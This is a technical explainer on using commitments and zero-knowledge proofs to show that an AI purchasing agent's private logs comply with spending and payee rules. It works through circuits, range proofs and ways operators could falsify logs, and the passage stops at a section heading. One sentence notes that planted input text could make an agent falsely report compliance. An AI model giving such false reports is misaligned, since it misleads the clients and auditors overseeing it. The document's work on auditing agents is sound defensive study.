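# Zero-knowledge proofs of policy compliance over private AI agent logs

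## What it means to prove compliance without showing the log

A zero-knowledge proof of policy compliance lets the operator of an AI agent convince someone else that the agent's recorded actions followed a rule, without disclosing the record. It combines two cryptographic techniques. A commitment fixes the hidden record so that nobody can alter it afterwards, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about the record is true without revealing anything else. Both techniques are decades old, but their use on AI agent logs dates from about 2025.

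Suppose a firm runs a purchasing agent on behalf of a client. The agent may spend at most 1,000 a day, and it may pay only the forty suppliers on a list the client has approved. The client wants assurance that the agent kept to both limits. The firm has negotiated its own discounts and does not want the client to see the prices or which of the forty suppliers it buys from. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of a specification for payments by AI agents, already defines constraints of this kind, called Allowed Payee, Amount Range and Budget.

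The operator here is the prover, because it holds the log and makes the proof. The client is the verifier, though an auditor, a regulator or a court's expert could stand in the same place. The action log is the time-ordered record of what the agent did. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft logging format submitted to the internet's main standards body, gives a fair idea of what an entry holds: a record identifier, a timestamp, the agent's identity and software version, the type of action, its details and outcome, and a field for whether the entry dates from before or after the action. One day of the purchasing agent's log might look like this, much shortened:

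| Record | Action | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | session start | |
| 1 | tool call | price query |
| 2 | payment | 420 to Arden |
| 3 | payment | 310 to Birch |
| 4 | message | delivery date, to Birch |
| 5 | payment | 180 to Corey |
| 6 | session end | |

The payments come to 910 and all three suppliers are on the list, so the agent complied. The difficulty is to show it.

Handing over the log would satisfy the client but reveal the operator's secrets. It would also create a second copy of any personal data in the log, and *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) points out that European data protection law limits processing to what the purpose requires. A client that only needs to know whether the agent complied does not need the prices in the log.

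Taking the operator's word has the opposite fault, because an operator can edit a log that it controls and no third party vouches for it. Emirdag (2026) argues in *SCITT AI Agent Execution* that such logs therefore fall short for regulators, courts and insurers. The agent's own assurance is even weaker, since anyone who can plant text in its input may be able to make it falsely report compliance. Language models are also unreliable at precise numeric checks, and Gopalakrishna adds that a statement such as "I verified it" doesn't specify an exact rule or bind anyone. The traditional compromise is an auditor sworn to secrecy, but the auditor still sees the whole log.

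### Fixing the log in place

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256. In practice, nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Russ Cox explains in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) that a hash can therefore serve as a commitment, because someone who gives out the hash of a file today cannot pass off a different file as the promised one tomorrow.

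A bare hash commits its maker to the data but does not reliably hide it. With forty suppliers and amounts in cents up to 1,000.00, there are only four million possible payments, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds and look for a match. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* requires merchants to sign each checkout with a randomized scheme before anyone hashes it, to defeat tables of precomputed hashes. The payment parameters that Sharif's format stores only as a hash are also open to this search, unless they include something unpredictable. The general remedy is to mix a long random number, called the blinding value, into the committed data.

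The Pedersen commitment does this with arithmetic. To commit to a value v, the operator picks a random r and publishes C = vG + rH, where G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group in which multiplying is easy and undoing the multiplication is infeasible. Every possible v fits a given C equally well, so C reveals nothing about v. Commitments can also be added, so the sum of the commitments to 420, 310 and 180 is a commitment to 910. A client who subtracts that sum from 1,000·G gets a commitment to the unspent 90 without learning either figure. The operator then only has to prove, with a range proof, that the hidden remainder is not negative.

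An operator can use a Merkle tree to commit to every entry in a long log with one short value. The operator hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the rule used for public logs of website certificates. A record's hash is H(0x00 ‖ record), and the hash of a pair is H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), where ‖ means joining end to end. The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. If the number of records is not a power of two, the left branch holds as many records as the largest power of two below that number.

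The seven records above have hashes L0 to L6. To show that record 3, the payment to Birch, is in the log, the operator supplies the record and three hashes: L2, the hash of the pair L0 and L1, and the hash covering records 4 to 6. The client hashes record 3 to get L3, combines it with L2, then with the hash of the first pair, then with the hash covering records 4 to 6, and checks that the result matches the root. A log of a million entries needs about twenty hashes. A similar list shows that yesterday's log is an unaltered beginning of today's. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes a closely related construction for an untrusted logger, which auditors challenge to show that old entries are still there. Without a zero-knowledge proof, this check exposes the record to the client. With one, the operator does the same recomputation inside the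 proof, and the client sees neither the record nor the neighbouring hashes.

A hash chain is simpler. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so if someone changes record 2, it no longer matches the hash in record 3. Updating that hash changes record 3, which then no longer matches the hash in record 4. But an operator who holds the whole chain can recompute every later hash. Someone else can detect the rewriting only if they already have a later hash from the original chain, which is why Sharif recommends storing a closing hash for each session in a separate system.

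### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

The standard definition, in the form that Yao, Barahimi and Ravi (2026), in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, give it, has a public input x, a secret witness w, and a relation R that a computer can check quickly. The prover wants to show that it has a w for which R(x, w) holds. In the running example x contains the commitment and the rule, and w is the log together with its blinding value. Three properties must hold:

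- Completeness: an honest prover with a valid witness convinces the verifier, except with negligible probability. (This has nothing to do with whether the log is complete.)
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no cheating prover can convince the verifier, except with negligible probability.
- Zero-knowledge: a simulator that knows x but not w can produce exchanges that nobody can feasibly tell apart from the real ones.

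In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) reasoned that a verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of a statement if it could have generated everything it saw knowing only that the statement is true.

A protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr illustrates all three, and Gopalakrishna gives a version small enough to check by hand. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 repeat after eleven values, so exponents are taken modulo 11. The prover's secret is s = 7, and the public value is y = 2⁷ = 13. The prover wants to show that they know s without revealing it.

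1. The prover picks a random number k = 3 and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, e = 5.
3. The prover sends z = k + e·s = 3 + 35 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2 to the power z equals a times y to the power e. On the left, 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. On the right, 13⁵ is 4, and 8 × 4 = 32, again 9. The verifier accepts.

A cheating prover fails because anyone who can answer two different challenges after sending the same a can compute the secret. For e = 6, the right answer is 3 + 42 = 45, or 1 modulo 11. Subtracting the first answer from this one gives 1 − 5 = −4, or 7 modulo 11, which is the secret. Someone who does not know the secret can therefore prepare for at most one challenge. In this toy group, a cheat still has a one-in-eleven chance of guessing the challenge, and anyone could find 7 by trying every exponent. Real groups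 are large enough to make both attacks infeasible.

The transcript leaks nothing, because anyone can fake one by working backwards. They can choose e = 2 and z = 9 first, then solve for a, which comes to 18, without using the number 7. The check passes because 2⁹ and 18 × 13² are both 6 modulo 23. A live exchange still persuades the verifier because a arrives before the verifier chooses e.

A recording of the exchange is therefore not convincing evidence for anyone who was absent, which would be a serious problem for an auditor arriving months later. The Fiat–Shamir transform solves this by having the prover compute e as a hash of a and the full statement, so a must be chosen before e. The result is a single message that anyone can check at any time.

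### From interactive proofs to zk-SNARKs

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, with examples from number theory. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson then showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP covers statements that are quick to check given the right evidence. Compliance with a spending cap is one of them, because a computer with the log can add up the payments and look up the payees. Researchers have therefore known for decades that an operator could prove compliance without showing the log. The obstacle was the length of the proofs and the computation they required.

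Joe Kilian found proofs far shorter than the evidence behind them, and Silvio Micali removed the back-and-forth between prover and verifier by treating a hash function as perfectly random. Gennaro, Gentry, Parno and Raykova trace this history in *Quadratic Span Programs and Succinct NIZKs*. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2011) replaced Micali's idealisation with a specific assumption about hash functions in *From Extractable Collision Resistance to Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments of Knowledge*, whose title gave the field the word SNARK. An "argument" is a proof that is sound only against cheats with limited computing power. In *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments for a von Neumann Architecture*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2013) built a system in which a client confirms that an untrusted server ran a program correctly by checking a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof sent as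 one message. Gopalakrishna credits *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), by Adapala and Alugubelly, with first proposing proofs of policy compliance over private agent data.

### The exact claim

Everything the operator asserts fits in one sentence: "I know a log that opens this commitment and satisfies this public predicate." A predicate is an exact yes-or-no test. In the usual notation, with PoK for "proof of knowledge", L for the log, r for the blinding value and P for the predicate:

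PoK{(L, r) : C = Commit(L, r) and P(L) = true}

The values before the colon are secret, and C and P are public. For the purchasing agent, P(L) is true if the payments in L dated on the given day total at most 1,000 and every payee is on the approved list.

The words "I know" are necessary because a Pedersen commitment is consistent with every possible value, so a compliant opening of C exists whatever the agent did. Proving that one exists would therefore show nothing about the agent's behavior. The operator has to prove that it knows such an opening, and since it cannot feasibly find a second opening, the one it knows is the log it committed to.

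The public part must also identify the day and rule version the proof covers, or the operator could reuse Monday's proof on Tuesday. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) includes a policy identifier and freshness parameters in the public statement, along with commitments to the action and its context. If the agent had spent 1,150, the operator could not produce a valid proof, and the client would receive nothing. The operator and client need to agree in advance what a missing proof means, because a server crash could also keep a proof from arriving.

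The proof hides the log, but the client can still see the policy. If the supplier list were also a trade secret, the operator could commit to the list too and prove that every payee is on it. The client would then need another reason to believe that the list doesn't include everyone, such as an auditor's signature on the commitment.

When to make the proof is also a separate choice. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that agents attach a proof to an action before it is carried out, and in *The Aegis Protocol* the agent also proves that its next action complies. Before the payment to Corey, such a proof would show that the 730 already spent plus the new amount stays within 1,000, and the payment system would refuse the payment without it. This can prevent a breach, provided the agent has no other way to pay. A proof made after the day ends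 cannot prevent a breach, but it can cover the whole log at once, including each action's outcome, and it doesn't delay purchases.

### Three separate questions

People who ask whether an agent complied may want to know whether the log satisfies the predicate, whether the log accurately records what happened, or whether the predicate expresses the rule they care about. A valid proof establishes only the first, assuming the cryptography is sound and the software has no faults.

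Suppose the agent made a fourth payment, 200 to a supplier not on the list, and the operator left it out before committing the log. The log still totals 910 and the proof still verifies, though true spending was 1,110. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, treat the match between recorded and actual behaviour as something that needs to be demonstrated. Gopalakrishna regards the same gap, between the committed value and the one in the system of record, as the approach's main limitation, ahead of the resources needed to generate proofs. That seems right for the purchasing agent, whose operator has the motive and the means to leave a payment out.

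An accurate log can satisfy a predicate that doesn't capture what the client wanted. For example, an agent with a daily cap of 1,000 can spend 950 ten minutes before midnight and another 950 ten minutes after. It has complied with the cap, but a client who wanted to limit overnight risk has nearly twice the exposure it intended. Gabbay concedes that certifying a formal specification does not show that it is the right one. Who writes the predicate also matters. Gopalakrishna does not let the agents write it, because a compromised agent could register a cap of 2³¹ and comply with it.

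## Turning a rule into a statement that can be proved

The client wrote the purchasing agent's limits in English, but a proof system accepts only equations, so someone has to rewrite each limit as arithmetic. According to Gopalakrishna, this can be done for ranges, thresholds, set membership, and Boolean combinations of these. Rules about the order of events or patterns in text can also be rewritten as arithmetic, with more work. Rules that call for judgement, such as whether a message is appropriate for a client, can't be rewritten this way.

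### Equations instead of a program

The arithmetic uses a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime and results wrap around at p. Every number except zero has an inverse, the number that multiplies with it to give 1. In a common format, the rank-one constraint system, each constraint requires the product of two sums of variables to equal a third sum. Additions inside a constraint need no extra constraints, while multiplying two hidden values generally requires a constraint of its own.

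This format has no loops, no branches and no "less than". Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie*, a system for enforcing network rules on encrypted traffic, give a small example of how to manage without them. To test whether x is zero, the prover supplies an extra value W, and the circuit contains two constraints:

y · x = 0

W · x = 1 − y

If x is 0, the lower equation forces y to be 1. If x is anything else, the upper one forces y to be 0, and the prover satisfies the lower one by setting W to the inverse of x. So y always correctly indicates whether x is 0. The circuit only checks the inverse the prover supplies, which avoids the hundreds of multiplications needed to compute it. Most efficient circuits use this trick somewhere.

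A circuit has no loops, so the engineer has to write out every repetition up to a fixed maximum. A circuit for one day's log might have 256 slots for entries, with the unused slots marked empty.

In the table below, vᵢ is the amount in entry i, and the flag sᵢ is 1 if the rule covers that entry and 0 if not. The payee is x, and a₁ to aₘ are the names on a list, coded as numbers. In the last three rows, p and q are conditions that equal 1 when true and 0 when false.

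| Kind of rule | Example | What the circuit checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on one value | no payment above 500 | v and 500 − v both lie between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Total over a period | at most 1,000 a day | 1,000 − Σsᵢvᵢ lies in that range, and so does every vᵢ |
| Count | at most 12 payments | 12 − Σsᵢ lies in that range |
| On a list | approved suppliers only | (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − aₘ) = 0 |
| Not on a list | no blocked suppliers | (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − aₘ) · w = 1 for some w |
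| Order of events | sign-off before payment | each state follows from the last state and the next entry |
| Both | approved and under 500 | pq = 1 |
| Either | under 500 or signed off | p + q − pq = 1 |
| Not | outside a blackout period | 1 − p = 1 |

### The spending cap, worked through

On another day the agent makes five payments, of 120, 75, 300, 40 and 210. They total 745, which leaves 255 of the 1,000 unspent. As before, the operator has to prove that this remainder, the slack, is not negative. A field has no negative numbers, so the operator instead proves that the slack is small enough to write in a few bits.

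The operator publishes a Pedersen commitment to each payment, from C₁ = 120G + r₁H to C₅ = 210G + r₅H, with a fresh random blinding value each time. Adding commitments adds the amounts and the blinding values separately, so the client can compute

C = C₁ + … + C₅ = 745G + rH, where r = r₁ + … + r₅

D = 1,000G − C = 255G − rH

D is a commitment to the slack. The client computed D, so the operator could not substitute another number. The range proof then works as follows.

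1. The operator writes 255 in ten bits, as 0011111111, and commits to each bit separately. It picks the ten blinding values so that, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, they add up to −r.
2. The client adds the ten bit commitments with the same weights and checks that the result is exactly D.
3. For each bit commitment B, the operator proves that the hidden value is 0 or 1 without revealing which.

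The last step uses two Schnorr proofs. If B hides 0, it is a multiple of H alone. If B hides 1, then B − G is a multiple of H alone. The operator must show that it knows the multiplier in one of the two cases. It proves the true case and fakes the proof for the other by choosing that proof's challenge first. The two challenges must add up to a value that the operator does not control, so it can fake only one proof. In a general-purpose circuit, the same check takes one constraint per bit, b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy.

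Without step 3, the operator could put any number into the lowest "bit" and leave the rest at zero. Gopalakrishna tried this on a working system, setting a "bit" to 2 and making 2,000 random attempts to forge the accompanying proof. The verifier rejected all of them. The paper acknowledges that this only checks the software, because the security depends on the mathematics.

The slack of 255 fits in eight bits, but a client who saw an eight-bit proof would learn that the slack was at most 255, and so that the agent had spent at least 745. The operator should instead choose the width based on the cap, regardless of the day's spending. Ten bits are enough here, because they reach 1,023 and so cover every slack from 0 to 1,000.

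If the agent had spent 1,100, the slack would be −100, which is p − 100 in the field. If p is a 255-bit prime, that number has 77 digits. It is too large to represent with ten bits, so the operator cannot construct a valid proof.

The operator could still cheat if the client checked only the total. Suppose the agent makes a sixth payment of 600, for a true total of 1,345, and the operator adds a seventh entry of minus 400. The commitments now add up to 945, the slack is 55, and the range proof on the slack passes. To prevent this, the operator must also give a range proof for every payment, and minus 400, stored as p − 400, fails it. Elements Project's *Confidential Transactions*, a scheme that hides the amounts in cryptocurrency payments, faces the same problem. A transaction can still balance when some outputs are negative, so without further measures a spender could create coins.

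A cap on a single value v needs two range proofs, one on v and one on the cap minus v, for much the same reason. Gopalakrishna works through a trading agent whose orders may not exceed $10 million, with amounts in cents and a width of 32 bits. Thirty-two bits reach about $42.9 million, so a forbidden order of $12.5 million passes the first proof, but it fails the second because the cap minus v is −$2.5 million. A negative order fails the first and passes the second. When both proofs hold, v and the cap minus v are each between 0 and 2³² − 1. Their sum is far too small to wrap around the modulus p, so ordinary arithmetic applies and v is at most the cap.

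Rules can also compare quantities other than money. *The Aegis Protocol* gives an agent a clearance level and data a classification level, both from 1 to 4, and requires that clearance minus classification be at least zero. Its sketch of the circuit treats both levels as public, so the verifier could do the subtraction without a proof. The proof becomes useful if the operator wants to hide the data's classification.

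### Which entries count

Adding up commitments works if the client knows that every payment shown belongs to the day in question. More often, the log covers weeks and mixes payments with messages and tool calls, and the operator wants to hide which entries are which. The circuit then has to compute the sum as Σsᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the amount in entry i, and sᵢ is 1 if that entry is a payment from the day in question and 0 otherwise.

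The circuit must compute each flag from the committed timestamp and action type, because an operator who chose the flags could set them to 0 for payments it wanted to hide. To check whether a time a is at or after a time b, the circuit writes a − b + 2ⁿ in n + 1 bits and reads the top bit, which is 1 if a is at or after b and 0 otherwise. With n = 4, comparing 9 with 5 gives 20 (10100 in binary), and comparing 5 with 9 gives 12 (01100). Each flag is the product of three bits, which show whether the action happened at or after the start of the day, whether it happened before the end of the day, and whether its type is "payment".

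A limit on the number of payments uses the same flags without the amounts. A minimum interval between payments gives another slack, the difference between consecutive timestamps minus the required gap, which must not be negative.

### Approved and forbidden payees

In a field, as in ordinary arithmetic, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Suppose the approved list had three suppliers, numbered 11, 23 and 42. A payment to supplier 23 gives (23 − 11)(23 − 23)(23 − 42) = 0. A payment to supplier 30, which is not on the list, gives 19 × 7 × (−12) = −1,596. The client learns that the product is zero but not which factor is zero.

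The same product works for a list of forbidden payees, but the operator must now show that the product is not zero. The operator does this by supplying its inverse w, because zero has no inverse.

The product needs more multiplications as the list grows, and a Merkle tree scales better for long lists. The client builds the tree over its approved suppliers and publishes the root, and the operator proves inside the circuit that a hidden path leads from the payee to that root. For forty suppliers, the path takes about six hashes. Each hash can require hundreds of constraints, while the whole product requires 39 multiplications, so the purchasing agent's client should use the product. For a list of many thousands, the Merkle tree would be the better choice.

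The client first sorts the list so that the operator can prove that a payee is missing from the tree. The operator then shows two adjacent entries in the tree, one below the payee's number and one above it. The payee would have to be between them, so it is not in the tree. *Privacy-Preserving Regular Expression Matching using Nondeterministic Finite Automata* (Luo, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system that used Merkle proofs of absence to show that an encrypted web lookup did not concern a blocked domain.

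### Rules about order

Suppose the client must sign off on each payment before the agent makes it, and each sign-off covers one payment. A finite automaton can express this rule, whereas a sum or a list cannot. The automaton has a few numbered states, reads the log one entry at a time, and changes state according to a fixed table. Here, state 0 means there is no unused sign-off, state 1 means there is one, and state 2 means the agent has broken the rule.

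| Current state | Next entry is a sign-off | Next entry is a payment | Next entry is anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For example, a log might record a price query, a sign-off, a payment, a message and a second payment, in that order. The automaton starts in state 0 and moves through states 0, 1, 0, 0 and 2. The second payment had no sign-off, so it moves the automaton to state 2, which has no exit. Any log with such a payment therefore ends in state 2, and an operator proves compliance by proving that the final state is 0 or 1.

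The circuit can check each step of the automaton against a list of allowed values. With the kinds of entry numbered 0, 1 and 2, the old state, the entry and the new state combine into one number, old + 3 × entry + 9 × new. Only nine values are allowed, one for each cell of the table, and the circuit checks that every step produces one of them. It also has to check that each of the three parts is 0, 1 or 2, because otherwise different steps could produce the same number.

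If two sign-offs arrive in a row, this automaton records only one, so it wrongly treats the second of two approved payments as a violation. Adding more states doesn't fully solve this, because a finite number of states can't count sign-offs without limit. The circuit can instead keep a running count, adding 1 for each sign-off and subtracting 1 for each payment, with a range proof after every entry that the count has not gone below zero.

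For a long log, the operator can split the proof into pieces instead of putting every step into one large circuit. *Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024), a system for proving facts about hidden text, uses a circuit that covers a small number of the automaton's steps and runs it repeatedly. Each proof also verifies the previous proof and starts from the state where that one ended. The verifier checks only the last proof, and the intermediate states stay hidden.

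### Combining conditions

Real policies combine conditions. For example, a policy might require that a payment go to an approved supplier and either be under 500 or have a sign-off. Engineers can encode true and false in more than one way, and the choice affects which operations take little computation.

| Encoding | p and q | p or q | not p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: true is 1, false is 0 | pq | p + q − pq | 1 − p |
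| Zhang and colleagues: true is any non-zero value, false is 0 | pq | p + q | zero test on p |
| Gabbay: true is 0, false is any positive value | p + q | pq | needs a further construction |

Zhang and colleagues chose an encoding that turns "or" into addition, which adds no work to the proof, because a text search checks whether a pattern matches at any of thousands of positions. A compliance rule mostly uses "and", since every payment must satisfy every condition, and Gabbay's encoding turns "and" into addition instead.

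Both newer encodings carry a risk because sums in a field can wrap around to zero. Gabbay expresses "a equals b" as (a − b)², which over ordinary numbers is zero only when a equals b. Modulo 13, however, 2² + 3² = 13 = 0, so two false equations whose sides differ by 2 and 3 would together pass as true. His mathematics uses whole numbers and fractions, where this cannot happen, and one of the proof systems he names, Zinc, works over the integers. *Zombie*'s compiler tracks how large each sum could get and adds constraints wherever it might wrap.

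### Where ordinary wording goes wrong

"At most 1,000 a day" sounds exact, but a circuit needs answers to several questions that the sentence leaves open.

The word "day" is obviously ambiguous, as the purchases on either side of midnight showed. A limit over any 24-hour period would catch them, but the circuit would have to do more work, adding up the preceding 24 hours of payments each time the agent pays. AP2 lets a client authorize an agent to pay at a frequency of DAILY, and requires only that payments be "sufficiently separated in time" to meet the frequency definition. It doesn't specify whether that means a new date or a gap of 24 hours.

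Calendar days also depend on the time zone. One of AP2's examples permits payments up to the last second of 30 April in Coordinated Universal Time. London is an hour ahead then, so a payment made there at half past midnight on 1 May would still qualify. London also has one 23-hour day and one 25-hour day each year, when the clocks change.

Refunds are harder to handle. If a supplier returns the 300, the agent's spending could be counted as 745 or 445. AP2's Budget adds each approved amount to a running total and doesn't mention refunds, which suggests 745. A client who prefers the net figure can't log refunds as negative payments, because that would allow the hidden minus 400 again. Refunds need their own entry type, with a positive amount, a link to an earlier payment, and a check that the refunds don't exceed that payment.

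Amounts need a currency and a unit. AP2 records payments in the smallest unit of the currency, so 27,999 means $279.99. It also defines the maximum of an Amount Range in whole cents, but its example is 100.50, and its Budget example is 1000.00. A programmer who compared that Budget figure directly with amounts in cents would cap the agent at ten dollars. The yen has no smaller unit, so 10,000 can mean 10,000 yen or 100 dollars, and a circuit that ignores the currency field would add the two together. If the client wants one cap across currencies, the rule has to specify the source and time of the exchange rate and the rounding method. To prove a division with rounding, the prover supplies the quotient and remainder, and the circuit multiplies back and checks that the remainder is smaller than the divisor.

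A rule that limits a count can be ambiguous about whether the current event is included. AP2's limit on repeat payments is satisfied as long as "the current occurrences" do not exceed the maximum. A maximum of 12 therefore allows 12 payments if that count includes the payment being checked, but 13 if it includes only earlier ones.

An agent with a limit of 500 per payment can buy something for 900 by splitting it into two payments of 450. If the client wants to limit the size of purchases, the circuit has to group payments by order number or supplier before it applies the limit. Limits per supplier, however, can let total spending grow. Dakota, a payments vendor, warns in its developer documentation that without an overall ceiling each payee has a separate budget. Adding a payee would then raise the total the agent can spend, although nobody approved a larger amount. Dakota therefore refuses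 to add a payee unless the resulting rule has an overall limit. It also forbids changes to the time window of an existing rule, because they would sort past spending into different periods.

Even "approved supplier" needs a definition. AP2 gives every merchant a unique identifier, a name and optionally a website, but its example of an approved list has only a name and a website. Two companies can share a name, so the circuit should compare identifiers.

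Anyone who builds spending-control software has to settle these same questions. With a zero-knowledge proof, the client and the operator have to agree on the definitions before the operator builds the circuit, because a client who sees only the proof can't notice an odd refund and ask about it, as an auditor reading the log could.

### Text

Some rules concern what the agent writes. A client might forbid it to send out payment card numbers. Programmers describe such patterns with regular expressions, in which `[0-9]{16}` means sixteen digits in a row. Every basic regular expression corresponds to a finite automaton that reads characters instead of log entries, so the method for sign-offs also covers text in principle. But a message can run to thousands of characters, and the automaton's table needs a row for every combination of state and character.

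Ordinary software also creates a privacy problem when it runs these automata, because the sequence of states it visits is enough to reconstruct the text, as Luo and colleagues point out. Their circuit avoids this by going through all the states in the same order at every character, whatever the text contains.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of constraints needed to search text for a word. They consider an office or school network where a filtering device, the middlebox, normally reads traffic to enforce rules. In *Zombie*, the user's computer proves that an encrypted packet obeys the rules, so the middlebox can let it through without reading it. The obvious circuit for finding a fixed word compares it with the text letter by letter, using three constraints per letter at each position in the text. *Zombie* instead treats the letters as digits of one large number in base 256. A single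 field element can hold 31 characters, so the circuit can compare the whole word at once by testing whether the difference between two such numbers is zero, which takes two constraints.

The paper then rewrites patterns to suit this trick. For "aa followed by b or cc", the usual method needs nine constraints per position. Making "or" free reduces that to eight. Rewriting the pattern as "aab or aacc" leaves two word comparisons, for a total of four constraints.

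*Zombie* can also require that two patterns occur close together. This reduces false matches, because many harmless strings look like a driving licence number, but far fewer appear within 100 characters of the words "driving license". The existing software processes each packet separately and keeps no state between packets, which *Zombie* describes as a restriction of the implementation. The software is therefore better suited to banning certain content in a message than to limiting how many such messages an agent sends in a day.

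*Reef*, by Angel and colleagues, starts from a committed document, which is closer to the situation of an operator with a committed log. The prover finds the match with ordinary software and then proves only that the match is valid. It can skip text that the pattern ignores. To prove that a document contains an "a" and somewhere later a "b", it looks up two characters, even if the document has millions. *Reef* also handles several requirements on the same text at once. For a text of two to six characters that must contain both an "a" and a "b", an ordinary non-deterministic automaton needs 17 states, and *Reef*'s needs six.

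How much of this carries over to agent logs depends on the rule. For example, proving that a document contains only the letters "a" and "b" still requires checking every character. Most compliance rules are prohibitions, and to prove that no message contains a card number, the operator has to account for every part of every message. *Reef* can prove that a text does not match a pattern, so this is possible, but the proof will rarely get shortcuts as large as those *Reef* achieves on DNA sequences of 32 million characters.

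A pattern also matches characters rather than meaning, so `[0-9]{16}` misses a card number written in four groups of four digits or spelled out in words. The client can widen the pattern to allow spaces and hyphens, but it may then match order numbers too.

### Writing the policy in a policy language

Few compliance officers will write constraints by hand. *zkGen*, by Lauinger, Ernstberger and Steinhorst, presents a small policy language called zkPolicy and a program that translates it into circuit code. A policy lists the values involved, marks each as secret or public, and names the cryptographic method that protects it, such as a particular commitment scheme. The rule is a short line like `0:value->-0:number`, which means the secret value must exceed the public number. The program takes ready-made circuits for the cryptography from a library and combines them with the comparison.

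For a rule about a value received over an encrypted web connection, this cut the description from 957 lines of circuit code to 22. Most of the reduction comes from the library, which handles the decryption that the long version has to spell out. For a rule about a committed age, which is much closer to a spending cap, the description shrank from 85 lines to 20. The program also refuses some policies whose proofs would reveal a secret, such as a test that a secret value equals a public one.

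zkPolicy supports only text and whole numbers. Its published description covers comparisons, conditions and loops but no operation for summing a list, so somebody would probably have to add a circuit for the daily total to the library. Lauinger and colleagues have also not yet defined the language formally. Until they do, nobody can prove that the generated circuit means the same as the policy, and a shorter policy is mainly easier to read and review.

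Gabbay's proposal of June 2026 instead starts with a language that already has an exact meaning. A policy author writes the rule in first-order logic, the standard formal language of "and", "or" and "for every". Fixed translation rules turn each formula into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when the formula is true. "For every entry" becomes a sum over the entries, which is zero only if each term is zero. Gabbay proves that the translation preserves meaning, the guarantee zkPolicy lacks.

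The data sits in a table whose columns can point to one another, so the language can also express step-by-step computations. His example is raising a number to a power. To certify that 2² = 4, the table has to contain a column for 2¹ = 2, and that column has to point to one for 2⁰ = 1. The five payments could go into a table of the same kind:

| Payment | 120 | 75 | 300 | 40 | 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
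| Running total | 120 | 195 | 495 | 535 | 745 |
| Previous column | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The policy would require each running total to equal the payment plus the previous column's total, and no total to exceed 1,000. It would also have to require each column to point to the one immediately before it. Gabbay's powers can be in any order, but here an operator who could choose any pointer could skip a payment. For example, if the last column pointed to column 1, its total would be 330.

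The certificate is sent with the action and has six parts: an identifier for the policy and the compiler version, the proposed action, the public data needed to check it, the approved key for verifying proofs, a hash of the proof system's settings, and the proof. Including the compiler version is sensible because two versions could turn the same policy into different circuits.

Gabbay writes the certified statement as "there exists" private data that satisfies the policy. With a Pedersen commitment to the log, the proof would have to show that the operator knows such data, not just that the data exists. The proposal is also still a design. Gabbay says that the translation into a form proof systems can run is still in progress, and gives no proving times, whereas *zkGen* already produces circuits that run.

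## Making sure the log is complete and true

On the day the agent made six payments, it spent 1,345 against a cap of 1,000. The range proofs on individual payments stop the operator from hiding the excess with a negative entry, but there are simpler ways to hide it. The operator can leave the sixth payment, of 600, out of the log, record it as 60, or route it through a second agent whose log the client doesn't know about. It can also keep two logs, one with the payment and one without, and choose between them later. In each case, the operator can give the circuit amounts that total less than 1,000. Every constraint then holds, and the client gets a valid proof even though the log is incomplete or false.

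Omitting a relevant action breaks log completeness, the property that every relevant action is in the log. Entering a false value breaks source integrity, the property that the numbers in the proof match those in the system of record, such as the bank's books. Committing to the log late lets the operator choose what the log contains after it knows what the client will ask. An operator can also get approval for one request and execute another, so that its record of approvals is accurate but the money goes somewhere that wasn't approved.

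### Committing before anyone asks

In Gopalakrishna's gateway, a service that checks proofs between agents, the audit log is a hash chain with hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ). The latest hash, called the chain head, depends on every entry in the log. If an operator sends its client the head of such a chain every ten minutes, the client can detect later changes to any entry covered by a head it has received. Suppose the agent needs a sign-off before each payment, and it paid Corey at noon without one. If the operator adds a sign-off that evening and dates it 11:55, the altered log will no longer produce the head that the client received at 12:10.

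If the operator sends a head only at midnight, it can rewrite that day's entries until then. Sending a head after every entry prevents this but lets the client count the entries, so it is better to send heads at short, fixed intervals. Every entry also needs a random blinding value, or the client could guess the payments and check the guesses against the heads.

An operator with two logs can still send one head to the client and another to the auditor. Each will receive proofs that match the head they hold, so they will notice only if they compare heads. Publishing the head in one place where everyone sees the same value would fix this. Gopalakrishna mentions a transparency log, a public append-only log like those used for website certificates, as a possible design for the chain head, though to remove a bottleneck rather than to solve this problem. With such a log, the client has to trust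 that it shows everyone the same head.

Early commitment does nothing about a payment that the operator never writes down, or about one it writes down wrongly at the time.

### One gateway for every action

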